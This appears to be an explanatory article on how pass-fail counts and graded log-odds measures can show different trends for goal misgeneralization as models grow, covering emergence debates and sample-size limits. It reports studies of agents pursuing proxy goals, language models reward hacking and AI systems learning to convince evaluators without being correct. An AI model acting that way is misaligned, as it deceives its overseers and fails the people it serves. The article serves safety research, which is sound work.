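# Pass-fail rates and graded measures of goal misgeneralization across model sizes

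## What is measured, and why model size matters

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an AI system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers trained it for. It can happen even when the reward was correct in every training case, because two different goals can earn the same reward in training but call for different behavior in new situations. To study whether the failure becomes more or less common as models grow, researchers can count the test episodes in which it happens or grade how strongly a model favors the wrong action. The two measures can show different trends for the same models. For example, the count may stay at zero over several model sizes and then jump, while the graded measure changes steadily.

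*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it shared the space with an expert bot that always took the right order, so following the bot earned as much reward as working out the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that takes a wrong order. The agent still steered competently around obstacles, but it followed the new bot and kept following it despite penalties that it could observe. Visiting the spheres in the right order is the *intended goal*, which the training signal was meant to teach. Following the other bot is the *proxy*, something that went along with the intended goal in training and that the system may pursue instead.

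When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is a *capability failure*, meaning the system does badly because it no longer acts competently towards any goal. The distinction matters in practice because an agent that stands still or moves at random in this environment usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while the agent that follows the wrong bot ends well below zero.

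Two definitions of goal misgeneralization are in use, and they differ in a way that affects comparisons across model sizes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which describes the well-known game agent that runs past a relocated coin, requires that the agent get a low reward in the new situation and that its behaviour look more like pursuing some reward than following a fixed mechanical policy. Shah and colleagues add that the system must be able to carry out the intended goal in the new situation, at least after a little tuning. Under this stricter definition, a model too weak for the intended task cannot count as a case. The rate of goal misgeneralization can therefore rise with model size simply because more models are capable enough to qualify, which makes the rate harder to extrapolate.

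*Reward hacking* is a different failure from goal misgeneralization, though the two can look similar from outside. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, define it as exploiting a misspecified objective to get high reward without meeting the intended goal. In their text versions of simple grid games, language models collected plenty of visible reward but did poorly on hidden safety objectives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another case, which it calls goal misspecification, in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right but no more likely to be right. Applying the training reward in the new situation distinguishes the two failures. A reward-hacking system scores high because the reward is flawed, while a system that has misgeneralized its goal scores low even though the reward was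 sound. Researchers do not always use the terms this way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) has reward hacking in its title, although every reward in the experiment was correct. The text calls the result goal misgeneralization, which is the better name.

### From test episodes to numbers

A test can reveal which goal a system pursues only in *distinguishing situations*, where the intended goal and the proxy require different actions. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define these situations precisely, using the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the corner. A maze is non-distinguishing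 if every best policy for reaching the corner is also a best policy for reaching the cheese. It is distinguishing if some best policy for the corner falls short of the best attainable return on the cheese by more than a set amount.

Their first theorem explains why training may not determine which goal an agent learns. If returns are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and one training maze in a hundred is distinguishing, an agent that always runs to the corner gives up at most a hundredth of the attainable return. Training that stops within a hundredth of the optimum can therefore produce that agent.

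The *outcome rate* is the share of test episodes that a *pass-fail rule* counts as proxy pursuit. These episodes are easy to count in a maze. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) put small agents into mazes with two objects, ran 100 episodes for each pair, and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. Free text has to be read before it can be scored, and researchers often use a *judge model* for this, a language model that scores another model's answers.

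The rate of proxy pursuit depends partly on how many episodes end in neither outcome. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) splits the rate of harmful actions into the probability that the model settles on either action, multiplied by the probability that it picks the harmful one when it does. The same split works for proxy pursuit. A model that finishes every episode and pursues the proxy in a tenth of them has a rate of 10 percent, but so does a model that gets lost in four episodes out of five and pursues the proxy in half of the rest. The second model has a much stronger tendency to pursue the proxy, which the overall rate doesn't show.

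A *graded measure*, such as an agent's return or the probability of an action, can take any value in a range. At each step, a network that chooses actions assigns a probability to every available action, and a language model assigns one to every possible next token (a piece of text). The *log-odds margin* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the proxy-consistent action's probability to the intent-consistent action's probability. It is measured in *nats*, and each additional nat multiplies the odds of the proxy-consistent action over the intent-consistent one by about 2.7.

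Suppose a model gives the proxy action a probability of 0.30 and the intended action 0.60, with 0.10 left for everything else. The odds are 1 to 2, and the margin is ln(0.30/0.60), or −0.69 nats. If the margin rises by one nat, to 0.31, the odds become 1.36 to 1, and the proxy's share of the cases where the model takes one of the two actions rises from 33 to 58 percent. In general, the share is 1/(1 + e^(−margin)). This is the logistic function, which Jaipersaud and Creager use to turn the gap between two answer tokens into a probability. They warn that the logistic function of an average margin is generally not the average of the probabilities. For example, two prompts with margins of 1 and −5 nats have an average margin of −2, which corresponds to 12 percent, but the average of their two probabilities is 37 percent.

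How a model chooses among options depends on how people run it. Under *sampling*, it picks an option at random in proportion to the probabilities. The *elicitation probability* is the chance that sampling from one fixed prompt produces a given behaviour. Under *greedy choice*, which practitioners call temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable option. In the example above, greedy choice gives the intended action every time before the shift and the proxy every time after it, while the proxy's share under sampling changes by 25 percentage points.

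Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) found this difference in their own results in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They built a language model that responded about half the time as "Alice", who answers questions with a certain label correctly, and half the time as "Bob", who refuses them. Further training on questions with that label raised the share of Alice answers from about half to nearly all. Accuracy should therefore have roughly doubled, but it rose only from 0.40 to 0.63, apparently because the accuracy test used greedy decoding, which magnified small imbalances in the original mixture. When the researchers sampled instead, in preliminary runs, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

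*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) reports several measures of a related fault, the tendency of small language models to repeat a tool call that has just failed. Once the failure was in the transcript, the log-probability of the failed call rose by about 1.03 nats per token, which is a 2.8-fold increase in per-token probability. Among four candidate calls, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Greedy decoding reproduced the failed call exactly on 19 percent of items, up from none. The last figure alone would make the problem look modest.

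### Scale and extrapolation

Model size usually means the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in a network. "Scale" is a looser term, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses for training computation, number of parameters and amount of training data, though it mostly plots results against computation. The choice of measure can change how models compare. For example, the language model Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of the earlier Gopher but used similar training computation. The scale at which an ability appears is also not fixed, since better data may produce the ability in a smaller model. The same caution applies to an *onset*, the smallest model size, or the first point in training, at which an outcome rate passes a chosen level.

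People want to extrapolate from small models to large ones because small models are cheap. Before a laboratory pays for a large model or releases it, it can train dozens of small ones, vary the random starting point (the *seed*), and measure how often each one pursues a proxy. Extrapolation is also tempting because the average prediction error of language models follows scaling curves that, as Wei and colleagues note, span more than seven orders of magnitude. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Alex Tamkin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described the aim as a question: "How do we not get surprised by the next generation of models?"

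Whether goal misgeneralization becomes a larger or smaller part of the danger as models grow depends on whether they increasingly fail by consistently pursuing one wrong goal or by behaving erratically. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) generally took at least 30 samples per question and split each model's error into a consistent part and a random part. As Qwen3 language models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. A single curve relating model size to consistency is therefore unlikely to fit every task.

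Extrapolating from smaller models is even less reliable if behaviour changes abruptly with scale, and Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that some of it does. They define an *emergent* ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For instance, GPT-3 models' scores on a test of simple arithmetic stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

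In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) named sharpness and unpredictability as the two defining properties of emergent abilities and attributed both mainly to the metric. They argue that the error rate per token improves smoothly with model size, but an all-or-nothing score makes this improvement look like a jump. They predicted that the jump would disappear if the same outputs were scored with partial credit, and tested this on arithmetic and on a large public benchmark.

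The dispute is still open. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, call the 2022 definition the most used in the academic literature and conclude that continuous metrics smooth some jumps but not others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of these jumps as contested. In reply to the metric explanation, Jason Wei has argued, according to Quanta Magazine, that only the right answer matters for abilities like arithmetic. His argument also applies to misgeneralized goals, since someone who deploys an agent may care only whether it went to the wrong destination.

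### How much direct evidence there is

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have run the same goal-misgeneralization task across a range of model sizes and scored the results with both pass-fail counts and a graded measure.

The closest study is by Mishra and colleagues, who turned school maths problems into four-option questions, always put the correct answer at option A, and trained language models with a reward for correct answers. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers shuffled. The models ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family, from 1 to 8 billion in Llama and from 1 to 4 billion in Gemma. The proxy is "always choose A", and every question whose correct answer is not A is a distinguishing situation. After training, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A about 99 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for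 a control trained on shuffled answers. Larger Qwen models stayed highly accurate and rarely used the shortcut. But the rate at which Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters chose A rose from 26 to 94 percent, and the researchers conclude that scale alone does not determine susceptibility.

Their measures all count answers: the share that are A, the share that are correct, and the share in which the written reasoning reaches the right number but the model picks the wrong letter. They don't report the log-odds margin between A and the correct letter, so we can't tell whether the larger Qwen models shifted partway towards A without changing their answers or didn't shift at all. We would need to know which to forecast how the next size up will behave.

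Other studies use graded measures but test only one model size or only small models. Jaipersaud and Creager use both pass-fail and graded scores, on a single model with 32 billion parameters. Gumaan uses both on six models, but the largest has 1.7 billion parameters and the fault studied is repetition. Shah and colleagues plot response probabilities for one model size, Gopher with 280 billion parameters. After a prompt containing ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the unknown values in a sum, Gopher asked "What's 6?" about a sum with no unknowns. The reinforcement-learning agents with the clearest proxies are much smaller. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines one with 3.5 million parameters.

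Anyone who wants an answer now has to piece it together from related work. Capability tests cover a wide range of model sizes and compare metrics directly, but they measure success at a task with no competing goal. In experiments with simple agents, researchers can separate the goal from its proxy at will, but the networks are small. Fine-tuned language models allow researchers to measure both judged answers and token probabilities, but a study that uses both may cover only one model size. Reward-hacking studies track unwanted behaviour in current language models, but they typically use a flawed reward rather than a sound one, so their trends apply to goal misgeneralization mostly by analogy.

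## How a pass-fail rule turns gradual change into a sudden one

A model's preference for a proxy can change by the same amount at every step up in size and still produce an outcome rate that jumps. Suppose, as a made-up example, that five models of increasing size always take either the proxy-consistent action or the intent-consistent one in the test situation. The log-odds in favour of the proxy action are −4 nats in the smallest model and rise by two nats with each step up in size, reaching 4 in the largest. Every step multiplies the odds of the proxy action by about 7.4.

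If a model samples a single choice, its proxy rate is the logistic function of the margin. For the smallest model, the rate is 1/(1 + e^4), or 1.8 percent. With greedy choice, the rate is 100 percent if the margin is above zero and 0 percent if it is below. A stricter rule might count an episode only if the model makes five proxy-consistent choices in a row, such as at five junctions on the way to a maze's corner. If the margin is the same at every junction and the choices are independent, the rate is the single-choice probability raised to the fifth power.

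| Model | Margin (nats) | One sampled choice | Greedy choice | Five sampled choices in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | −4 | 1.8% | 0% | about 0% |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% | 0% | 0.002% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | tie | 3.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 88.1% | 100% | 53% |
| 5 (largest) | 4 | 98.2% | 100% | 91% |

Under greedy choice, Models 1 and 2 look identical, and Model 4 looks like a different kind of system. A real network would almost never have an exact tie like Model 3's, and even a tiny margin would determine every greedy choice.

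The five-in-a-row rate grows fastest, in relative terms, where the change is hard to see. Between Models 2 and 3 it rises about 1,300-fold, which is barely visible on an ordinary chart. Between Models 3 and 4 it rises only 17-fold, but this looks like a sudden jump because it adds 50 percentage points.

Requiring a run of five makes the rise look sudden mainly because the rise comes later, after several models that all seem to score zero. The single-choice rate passes 50 percent at a margin of 0, a run of five passes it at 1.9 nats, and a run of twenty at 3.3. The run of five also makes the curve steeper, but this is only a small part of the effect. The single-choice rate climbs by at most 25 percentage points per nat and the five-in-a-row rate by at most 33, and no run, however long, climbs by more than 37.

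The opposite rule counts an episode as misgeneralized if *any* of its five choices is proxy-consistent. Under this rule, the five models' rates are 8.7, 47 and 97 percent, then nearly 100 percent for the two largest, so misgeneralization seems to rise early and level off.

These figures for runs all assume that an agent's choices are independent, which is doubtful if the agent is pursuing a goal. An agent that picks a destination at the start and sticks to it makes the same choice all five times, so its five-in-a-row rate equals its single-choice rate. For Model 3, that rate would be 50 percent instead of 3.1 percent. Real agents probably fall somewhere in between, and the more coherently they pursue the proxy, the further their five-in-a-row rate rises above the fifth power of their single-choice rate.

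### The same arithmetic in reverse

Suppose the margin falls as models grow, from 4 nats in the smallest to −4 in the largest. The greedy rate drops from 100 percent to zero, and by the fourth model the five-in-a-row rate is 0.002 percent. A developer looking at either rate could reasonably conclude that scaling had fixed the problem around the middle size.

The models still sometimes take the proxy action after the pass-fail count reaches zero. In 1,000 sampled choices, the fourth model would take it about 119 times and the largest about 18 times. The margin fell by two nats at every step up in model size, including the step where the count reached zero.

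*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes tests in which researchers sent models the same prompts repeatedly, with 100 samples per configuration. Every model failed at least some of the time, and harmful responses appeared at every temperature tested. The researchers warn that three or fewer samples under conservative settings cannot guarantee that a model is free of failures. The tests measured failures to refuse harmful requests, not misgeneralized goals, but the sampling problem is the same. A tester who draws three samples from a model with an 11.9 percent proxy rate will see no proxy action 68 percent of the time.

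Developers can adjust sampling temperature continuously, and greedy choice is the limit as it approaches zero. Sampling at temperature T divides the margin by T, so the proxy rate becomes 1/(1 + e^(−margin/T)). With a margin of −2 nats, the rate is 11.9 percent at temperature 1, 1.8 percent at 0.5 and 0.03 percent at 0.25. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) starts from a curve of this form, taken from the statistics of exam questions. Its slope parameter corresponds to 1/T, and the curve approaches a step as the slope grows without limit. Two teams could therefore test identical models at different temperatures and publish differently shaped trends.

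### The general formulas

The best-known version of the argument concerns abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues assume, for illustration, that a model's average loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

The loss here is the negative log-probability of the correct token, so the probability of getting one token right is exp(−(N/c)^α). If a task requires L correct tokens and the tokens are independent, then

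accuracy(N) ≈ [exp(−(N/c)^α)]^L

For example, let c be one billion and α be −0.5. At one, ten and a hundred billion parameters, the model gets a single token right 37, 73 and 90 percent of the time, but it gets a whole five-token answer right only 0.7, 21 and 61 percent of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues contrast this with token edit distance, which is roughly the number of tokens someone would have to correct. Its expected value is about L times the per-token error rate, so it falls in proportion to that rate. The equivalent measure for proxy pursuit is the average number of proxy-consistent choices out of five, which is 0.1, 0.6, 2.5, 4.4 and 4.9 for the models in the table.

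Raising the probability to the power L multiplies the loss by L, which under a power law has the same effect as shrinking the model by a factor of L^(1/|α|). With α at −0.5, a model needs 25 times as many parameters to get five tokens right as often as a smaller model gets one right. On a logarithmic size axis, the long-answer curve is the short-answer curve moved to the right, with no change in steepness. The long-answer curve looks like a jump because the move brings its flat left-hand end into the range of sizes that people test. In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) reach the same factor by a different argument, in a bound on the scale at which a model passes a test that requires k correct fields at once.

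Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but say that the approximation still gives the right qualitative picture. A bigger problem in applying their argument to proxy pursuit is that the power law describes loss on a model's training objective. There is no particular reason why the probability of a proxy action should follow the same law, or even keep moving in one direction as models grow. The exponent L still applies to any rule that requires several choices in a row.

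Many pass-fail rules involve no sequence at all, only a cut-off on a score. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the general form as

A_s = P(Z_s > τ)

where Z_s is a continuous score for a model of scale s, τ is the cut-off and A_s is the rate that the benchmark reports. If the score is z_s = a log s + b, with a above zero, it gains the same amount with every tenfold increase in scale, yet the rate goes straight from 0 to 1 when the score crosses τ. Greedy choice between two actions fits this form, with the margin as the score and zero as the cut-off. So does a rule that counts an answer as misaligned when a judge model scores it below 30 out of 100, apart from the direction of the inequality.

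Alpay and Alakkad prove that such a jump can occur however small the steps in the underlying score are. In their example, a model's confidence at scale λ is 1 − 1/λ and the cut-off is 0.9. The pass-fail score flips at λ = 10, although the confidence rises only from 0.889 at λ = 9 to 0.900. The onset also depends on the cut-off, so a reported onset means very little without it. Raising the cut-off to 0.99 moves the flip from scale 10 to scale 100, although the models are the same.

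### What a limited number of episodes can detect

Sampled rates avoid the greedy step, but the number of episodes limits how small a nonzero rate they can show. With 100 episodes, the smallest is 1 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues define a test's resolution as one divided by the number of test cases, and they count poor resolution among the causes of apparent emergence.

Model 1 in the table has a true rate of 1.8 percent, or about one proxy action in 56 choices. The chance that 100 independent episodes contain no proxy action is 0.982^100, or about 16 percent, so roughly one research team in six would report a rate of zero. To bring that chance below 5 percent, a team would need 166 episodes.

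Zero cases in 100 episodes is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3 percent. For n episodes with no cases, the upper limit on the true rate p is about 3/n, which comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule for samples of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written for surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications.

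Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests. Zero harmful answers to 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57 percent on the rate of harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts would still give none in 520 prompts 59 percent of the time, and reducing that chance to below 5 percent would take almost 3,000 prompts. Comparing two models is harder. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent with 80 percent reliability takes about 3,700 prompts per model. A trend across model sizes is made up of such comparisons, so most small changes near zero will go undetected.

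A strict rule makes infrequent proxy behavior much harder to detect. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one proxy case from Model 2, a researcher needs 24 episodes when scoring single sampled choices, but about 124,000 when a case requires five proxy choices in a row.

These figures also assume that the episodes are independent, but test sets often consist of variations on a few templates. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the actual sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get the useful sample size, where m is the number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between them. A hundred mazes made from ten layouts, with a correlation of 0.1, carry about as much information as 53 unrelated mazes. The correction is approximate, but a positive correlation always makes zeros easier to get by luck.

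The usual error bar has zero width when the observed rate is zero, because its width depends on √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that this wrongly suggests certainty, and recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval instead. For zero cases in 100 runs, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7 percent. On a chart of proxy rate against model size, the usual method would give the smallest models a row of zeros with no visible error, making the later rise look much more abrupt than the data justify.

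When a model samples its actions, a measured rate of zero can become positive with more episodes. A greedy model in a deterministic environment behaves identically each time it faces the same situation, so only new test situations add information.

### Test items with different margins

So far every test item has had the same margin. In a real test set, the proxy will be more attractive in some situations than in others, and this smooths a greedy rate. Suppose the margins across items follow a normal curve with mean μ and spread (standard deviation) σ. The model takes the proxy action on every item whose margin is above zero, so

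greedy rate = P(margin > 0) = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the cut-off formula again, with the randomness now coming from the choice of item.

As the mean margin rises from −4 to 4 nats, as in the table, the greedy rates depend on how varied the items are. If the items are very similar (σ = 0.5), the rates are 0, 0.003, 50, 99.997 and 100 percent, so the change is still sudden. If they are varied (σ = 4), the rates are 16, 31, 50, 69 and 84 percent, a more gradual rise than the sampled rate on a single item. Each item still flips all at once, but different items flip at different model sizes. With this much variety, greedy choice and sampling also give similar rates: at a mean margin of −4, the sampled rate would be about 18 percent, compared with the greedy 16.

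A sharp greedy curve may therefore be due only to a uniform test set. The same agents are likely to produce a sharper curve on a hundred mazes with the cheese always the same distance from the corner than on a hundred mazes where that distance varies.

In principle, a researcher can invert the formula to recover a graded measure from greedy counts. A rate of 16 percent means that the average item is one standard deviation below the cut-off. But this measure is in units of the spread, which may also change with model size. A rise from 16 to 31 percent could mean that the mean margin went from −4 to −2 while the spread stayed at 4. It could equally mean that the spread doubled to 8 while the mean stayed at −4, in which case the model's average preference hasn't changed.

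Mixing different kinds of item can also create a false onset. Zhao describes how an overall score can stagnate and then rise when easy items get worse or level off while hard ones improve. In an invented example of proxy pursuit, the conflict between proxy and intended goal is obvious in half the items and subtle in the other half. Across five model sizes, the proxy rate is 40, 20, 0, 0 and 0 percent on the obvious items and 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent on the subtle ones. The overall rate is therefore 20, 20, 20, 30 and 40 percent. It seems to start rising after the third model, although the rate on the subtle items had been rising from the start.

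### When only competent episodes count

When a rule counts proxy pursuit only if the agent reaches the proxy, the outcome rate is the product of competence and preference. Competence is the chance that the agent reaches either destination, and preference is the proxy's share of the episodes in which it reaches one. The outcome rate can therefore rise with model size even if preference never changes. For example, if preference stays at 0.6 while competence rises from 0.05 in the smallest model to 0.95 in the largest, the outcome rate rises from 3 to 57 percent. This nineteen-fold increase comes entirely from competence, so it would be a mistake to read it as an increase in goal misgeneralization.

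Competence often depends on getting many steps right in a row, so it can jump for the reasons already described. An agent that makes each move correctly with probability 0.9 completes a 30-move route 4 percent of the time, while an agent with probability 0.99 per move completes it 74 percent of the time. With the preference still at 0.6, the outcome rate rises from 2.5 to 44 percent.

The obvious correction is to divide the share of episodes that end at the proxy by the share that reach either destination. This works in principle, but weak models finish too few episodes to give a precise estimate. If 5 episodes out of 100 finish and 3 of them end at the proxy, the estimated preference for the proxy is 60 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson interval from 23 to 88 percent. The smallest models therefore provide almost no information about preference, although any extrapolation depends heavily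 on them.

Dividing by the number of finished episodes also fails if one destination is harder to reach than the other. Suppose an agent heads for each goal half the time, reaching the corner in 90 percent of its attempts and the cheese in only 30 percent. The corner, which is the proxy goal, then accounts for 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75 percent, of finished episodes. If a larger agent still heads for each goal half the time but reaches the cheese as reliably as the corner, the proxy's share falls to 50 percent, and this apparent improvement comes entirely from being better at finding the cheese.

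The first of two partial remedies is to measure competence at the proxy directly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their trained mouse agents in distinguishing mazes and gave a point the first time the mouse reached the corner. They never used this score in training. The trends in proxy return mirrored those in true return, which suggests that the agents could still pursue the corner and had not simply become incompetent.

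The alternative is to make the test so easy that competence hardly varies. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise existing tests of behavioural tendencies for confusing tendency with capability when the difficulty of the situations varies. Their own multiple-choice questions are deliberately easy. Two of the three options appeal to opposite biases, and a strongly biased model should never pick the third. The third option lowers the score of a model that answers at random. A proxy test could also include an option that serves neither goal, and a model that often picked it would be showing a capability failure.

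### Gradual on which scale?

Whether a change looks gradual depends on the scale, so a graded measure doesn't simply show the truth that the count distorts. In the table, the margin rises by two nats each time, while the sampled rate rises by 10, 38, 38 and 10 percentage points. The rate changes less near the ends because a probability cannot go below 0 or above 1. If the probability instead rises evenly, say from 2 to 26, 50, 74 and 98 percent, the margin rises by 2.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 2.8 nats.

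Alpay and Alakkad prove that small steps in confidence stay small under any uniformly continuous metric, meaning one where a small enough change in confidence guarantees a small change in the score anywhere on the range. Log-odds do not meet this condition, because they grow without limit in size as confidence approaches 0 or 1. A rise in probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand increases the log-odds by 4.6 nats, more than two full steps in the table, but is invisible on a chart of rates. Choosing a graded measure, like choosing a cut-off, therefore means deciding which changes to magnify. The change in log-odds may be the most useful number available to a researcher who wants early warning of a growing preference, but it hardly matters yet to a company that expects a few hundred uses.

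The larger limit is that the arithmetic above assumed a margin that moves smoothly. It shows that a pass-fail rule is enough to produce a jump, but not that any particular jump came about that way. Schaeffer and colleagues seem to have wavered on this. In the preprint, they conclude in the caption of their central figure that emergent abilities "are created by the researcher's choice of metrics". In the published caption, they conclude only that the choice of metric can explain them, although they keep the stronger wording in the caption's title.

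There is evidence that some underlying quantities do change abruptly, at least during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous discontinuities in several continuous measures, including word length and the divergence between probability distributions, and interprets their timing as a sign that the network really reorganises internally. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), cites other sharp transitions within single training runs, in continuous metrics, losses on individual examples and internal representations. Zhao asks for stronger evidence that a new mechanism has formed, from interventions such as disabling a component and checking that the ability disappears. None of this work measured a preference between a proxy and an intended goal, so it does not show whether proxy margins change abruptly or gradually.

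Greedy counts can't show whether a preference changed gradually or suddenly. A family of four models with margins of −3, −1, 1 and 3 nats would have greedy rates of 0, 0, 100 and 100 percent, and so would a family with margins of −3, −3, 3 and 3, although the preference grows steadily in the first and jumps in the other. Sampling would tell them apart at the second model, which takes the proxy action 27 percent of the time in the steady family and 5 percent of the time in the other.

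## Capability tests scored both ways

Researchers have tested abilities such as arithmetic and answering exam questions at several model sizes, using both pass-fail rules and graded measures. Changing the scoring method removes some sudden jumps in performance but not others. In some experiments, one training run produces a jump and another with the same data and settings produces a smooth curve. Many of the models are old. Experiments on GPT-3 and LaMDA, which date from the early 2020s, are still useful as evidence about metrics but not about current abilities.

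### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered through its public interface in March 2023, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. For answers of four or five digits, the share of completely correct answers rose sharply with model size. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly.

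They also predicted that the small models' accuracy was low but not zero. To check, they generated more test questions, and all four models scored above chance on both tasks. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, consistent with their formula.

Berti and colleagues dispute both results. They argue that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 is off by 7,000 but has only one token wrong. This is fair, but it doesn't show that the outputs changed suddenly. They also object that the larger test is plotted on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look gentle. That objection is about which scale matters, since the small models scored above zero and the largest was still far better in percentage points.

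Gaps between model sizes can also make progress look sudden. Berti and colleagues cite an older result in which accuracy on three-digit addition was 1 percent at 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. In log-odds, accuracy rose by 2.2 nats between the first two sizes and by 3.8 nats between the last two. But the first increase in size was roughly twofold, while the second was 13-fold. Per tenfold increase in size, the gain fell from 6.4 nats to 3.4, so on this scale progress slowed where the percentages seem to jump.

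If jumps came from real changes in the models, they should appear under any reasonable metric. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for them in BIG-Bench, a public benchmark with at least 220 tasks, using a formula from earlier work on the benchmark:

emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared step between neighbouring sizes)

The sign is positive if the model with the highest result is larger than the model with the lowest. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed any evidence of emergence. The researchers also used a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, and two metrics accounted for more than 92 percent of its cases. One was *exact string match*, which gives 1 if the whole output is right and 0 otherwise. The other was *multiple choice grade*, which gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability.

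Berti and colleagues think the cut-off for the emergence score, which they give as 100, was too strict. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent get only 8.5, although most people would call that a jump. A perfectly steady rise across four models gets 3. This objection doesn't apply to the 92 percent figure, which comes from the hand labels. But that figure would mean little if BIG-Bench used only those two metrics for nearly all its tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the benchmark often scores a task in several ways, and that the jumps are missing under the other metrics. They also warn that the tasks, metrics and model families give tens of thousands of combinations, some of which could look like jumps by chance.

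To test the effect of the metric directly, they turned to LaMDA, a family of Google models whose outputs were available through BIG-Bench. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple choice grade jumped and rescored them with the *Brier score*, which for a single question is

Brier score = Σ (probability given to the option − outcome)²

The Brier score sums the squared differences between each option's predicted probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest, so lower is better. If the probability of the correct answer to a two-option question rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the multiple choice grade goes from 0 to 1, while the Brier score falls only from 0.52 to 0.48. LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, though Berti and colleagues note that one of the four tasks had shown no jump under the original measure.

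Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, and found that the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cut-off, an "ability" to rebuild images suddenly appeared. They got the same effect in networks that classify handwritten characters when they counted only several correct classifications in a row as a success. These experiments show that the choice of measure can create a jump in real networks, but not that it caused the published jumps.

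The paper does not rule out emergent abilities in language models. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that it also does not explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when. Developers can therefore still be surprised by a jump, even if they later learn that it came from the metric.

### A turning point that remains

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found a turning point in performance that remained when they used graded scores. They trained more than 30 language models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted the models' abilities against *pre-training loss*, the average error in predicting the next token of that text. In the main experiment, they tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters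 at regular points during training. Models of different sizes did about equally well at the same loss.

On eight of twelve test sets, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, performance stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. The four were MMLU (four-option exam questions in English), C-Eval (a similar test in Chinese) and two versions of a set of school maths problems. The 28 smaller models trained on 500 billion tokens or fewer stayed close to guessing on all four.

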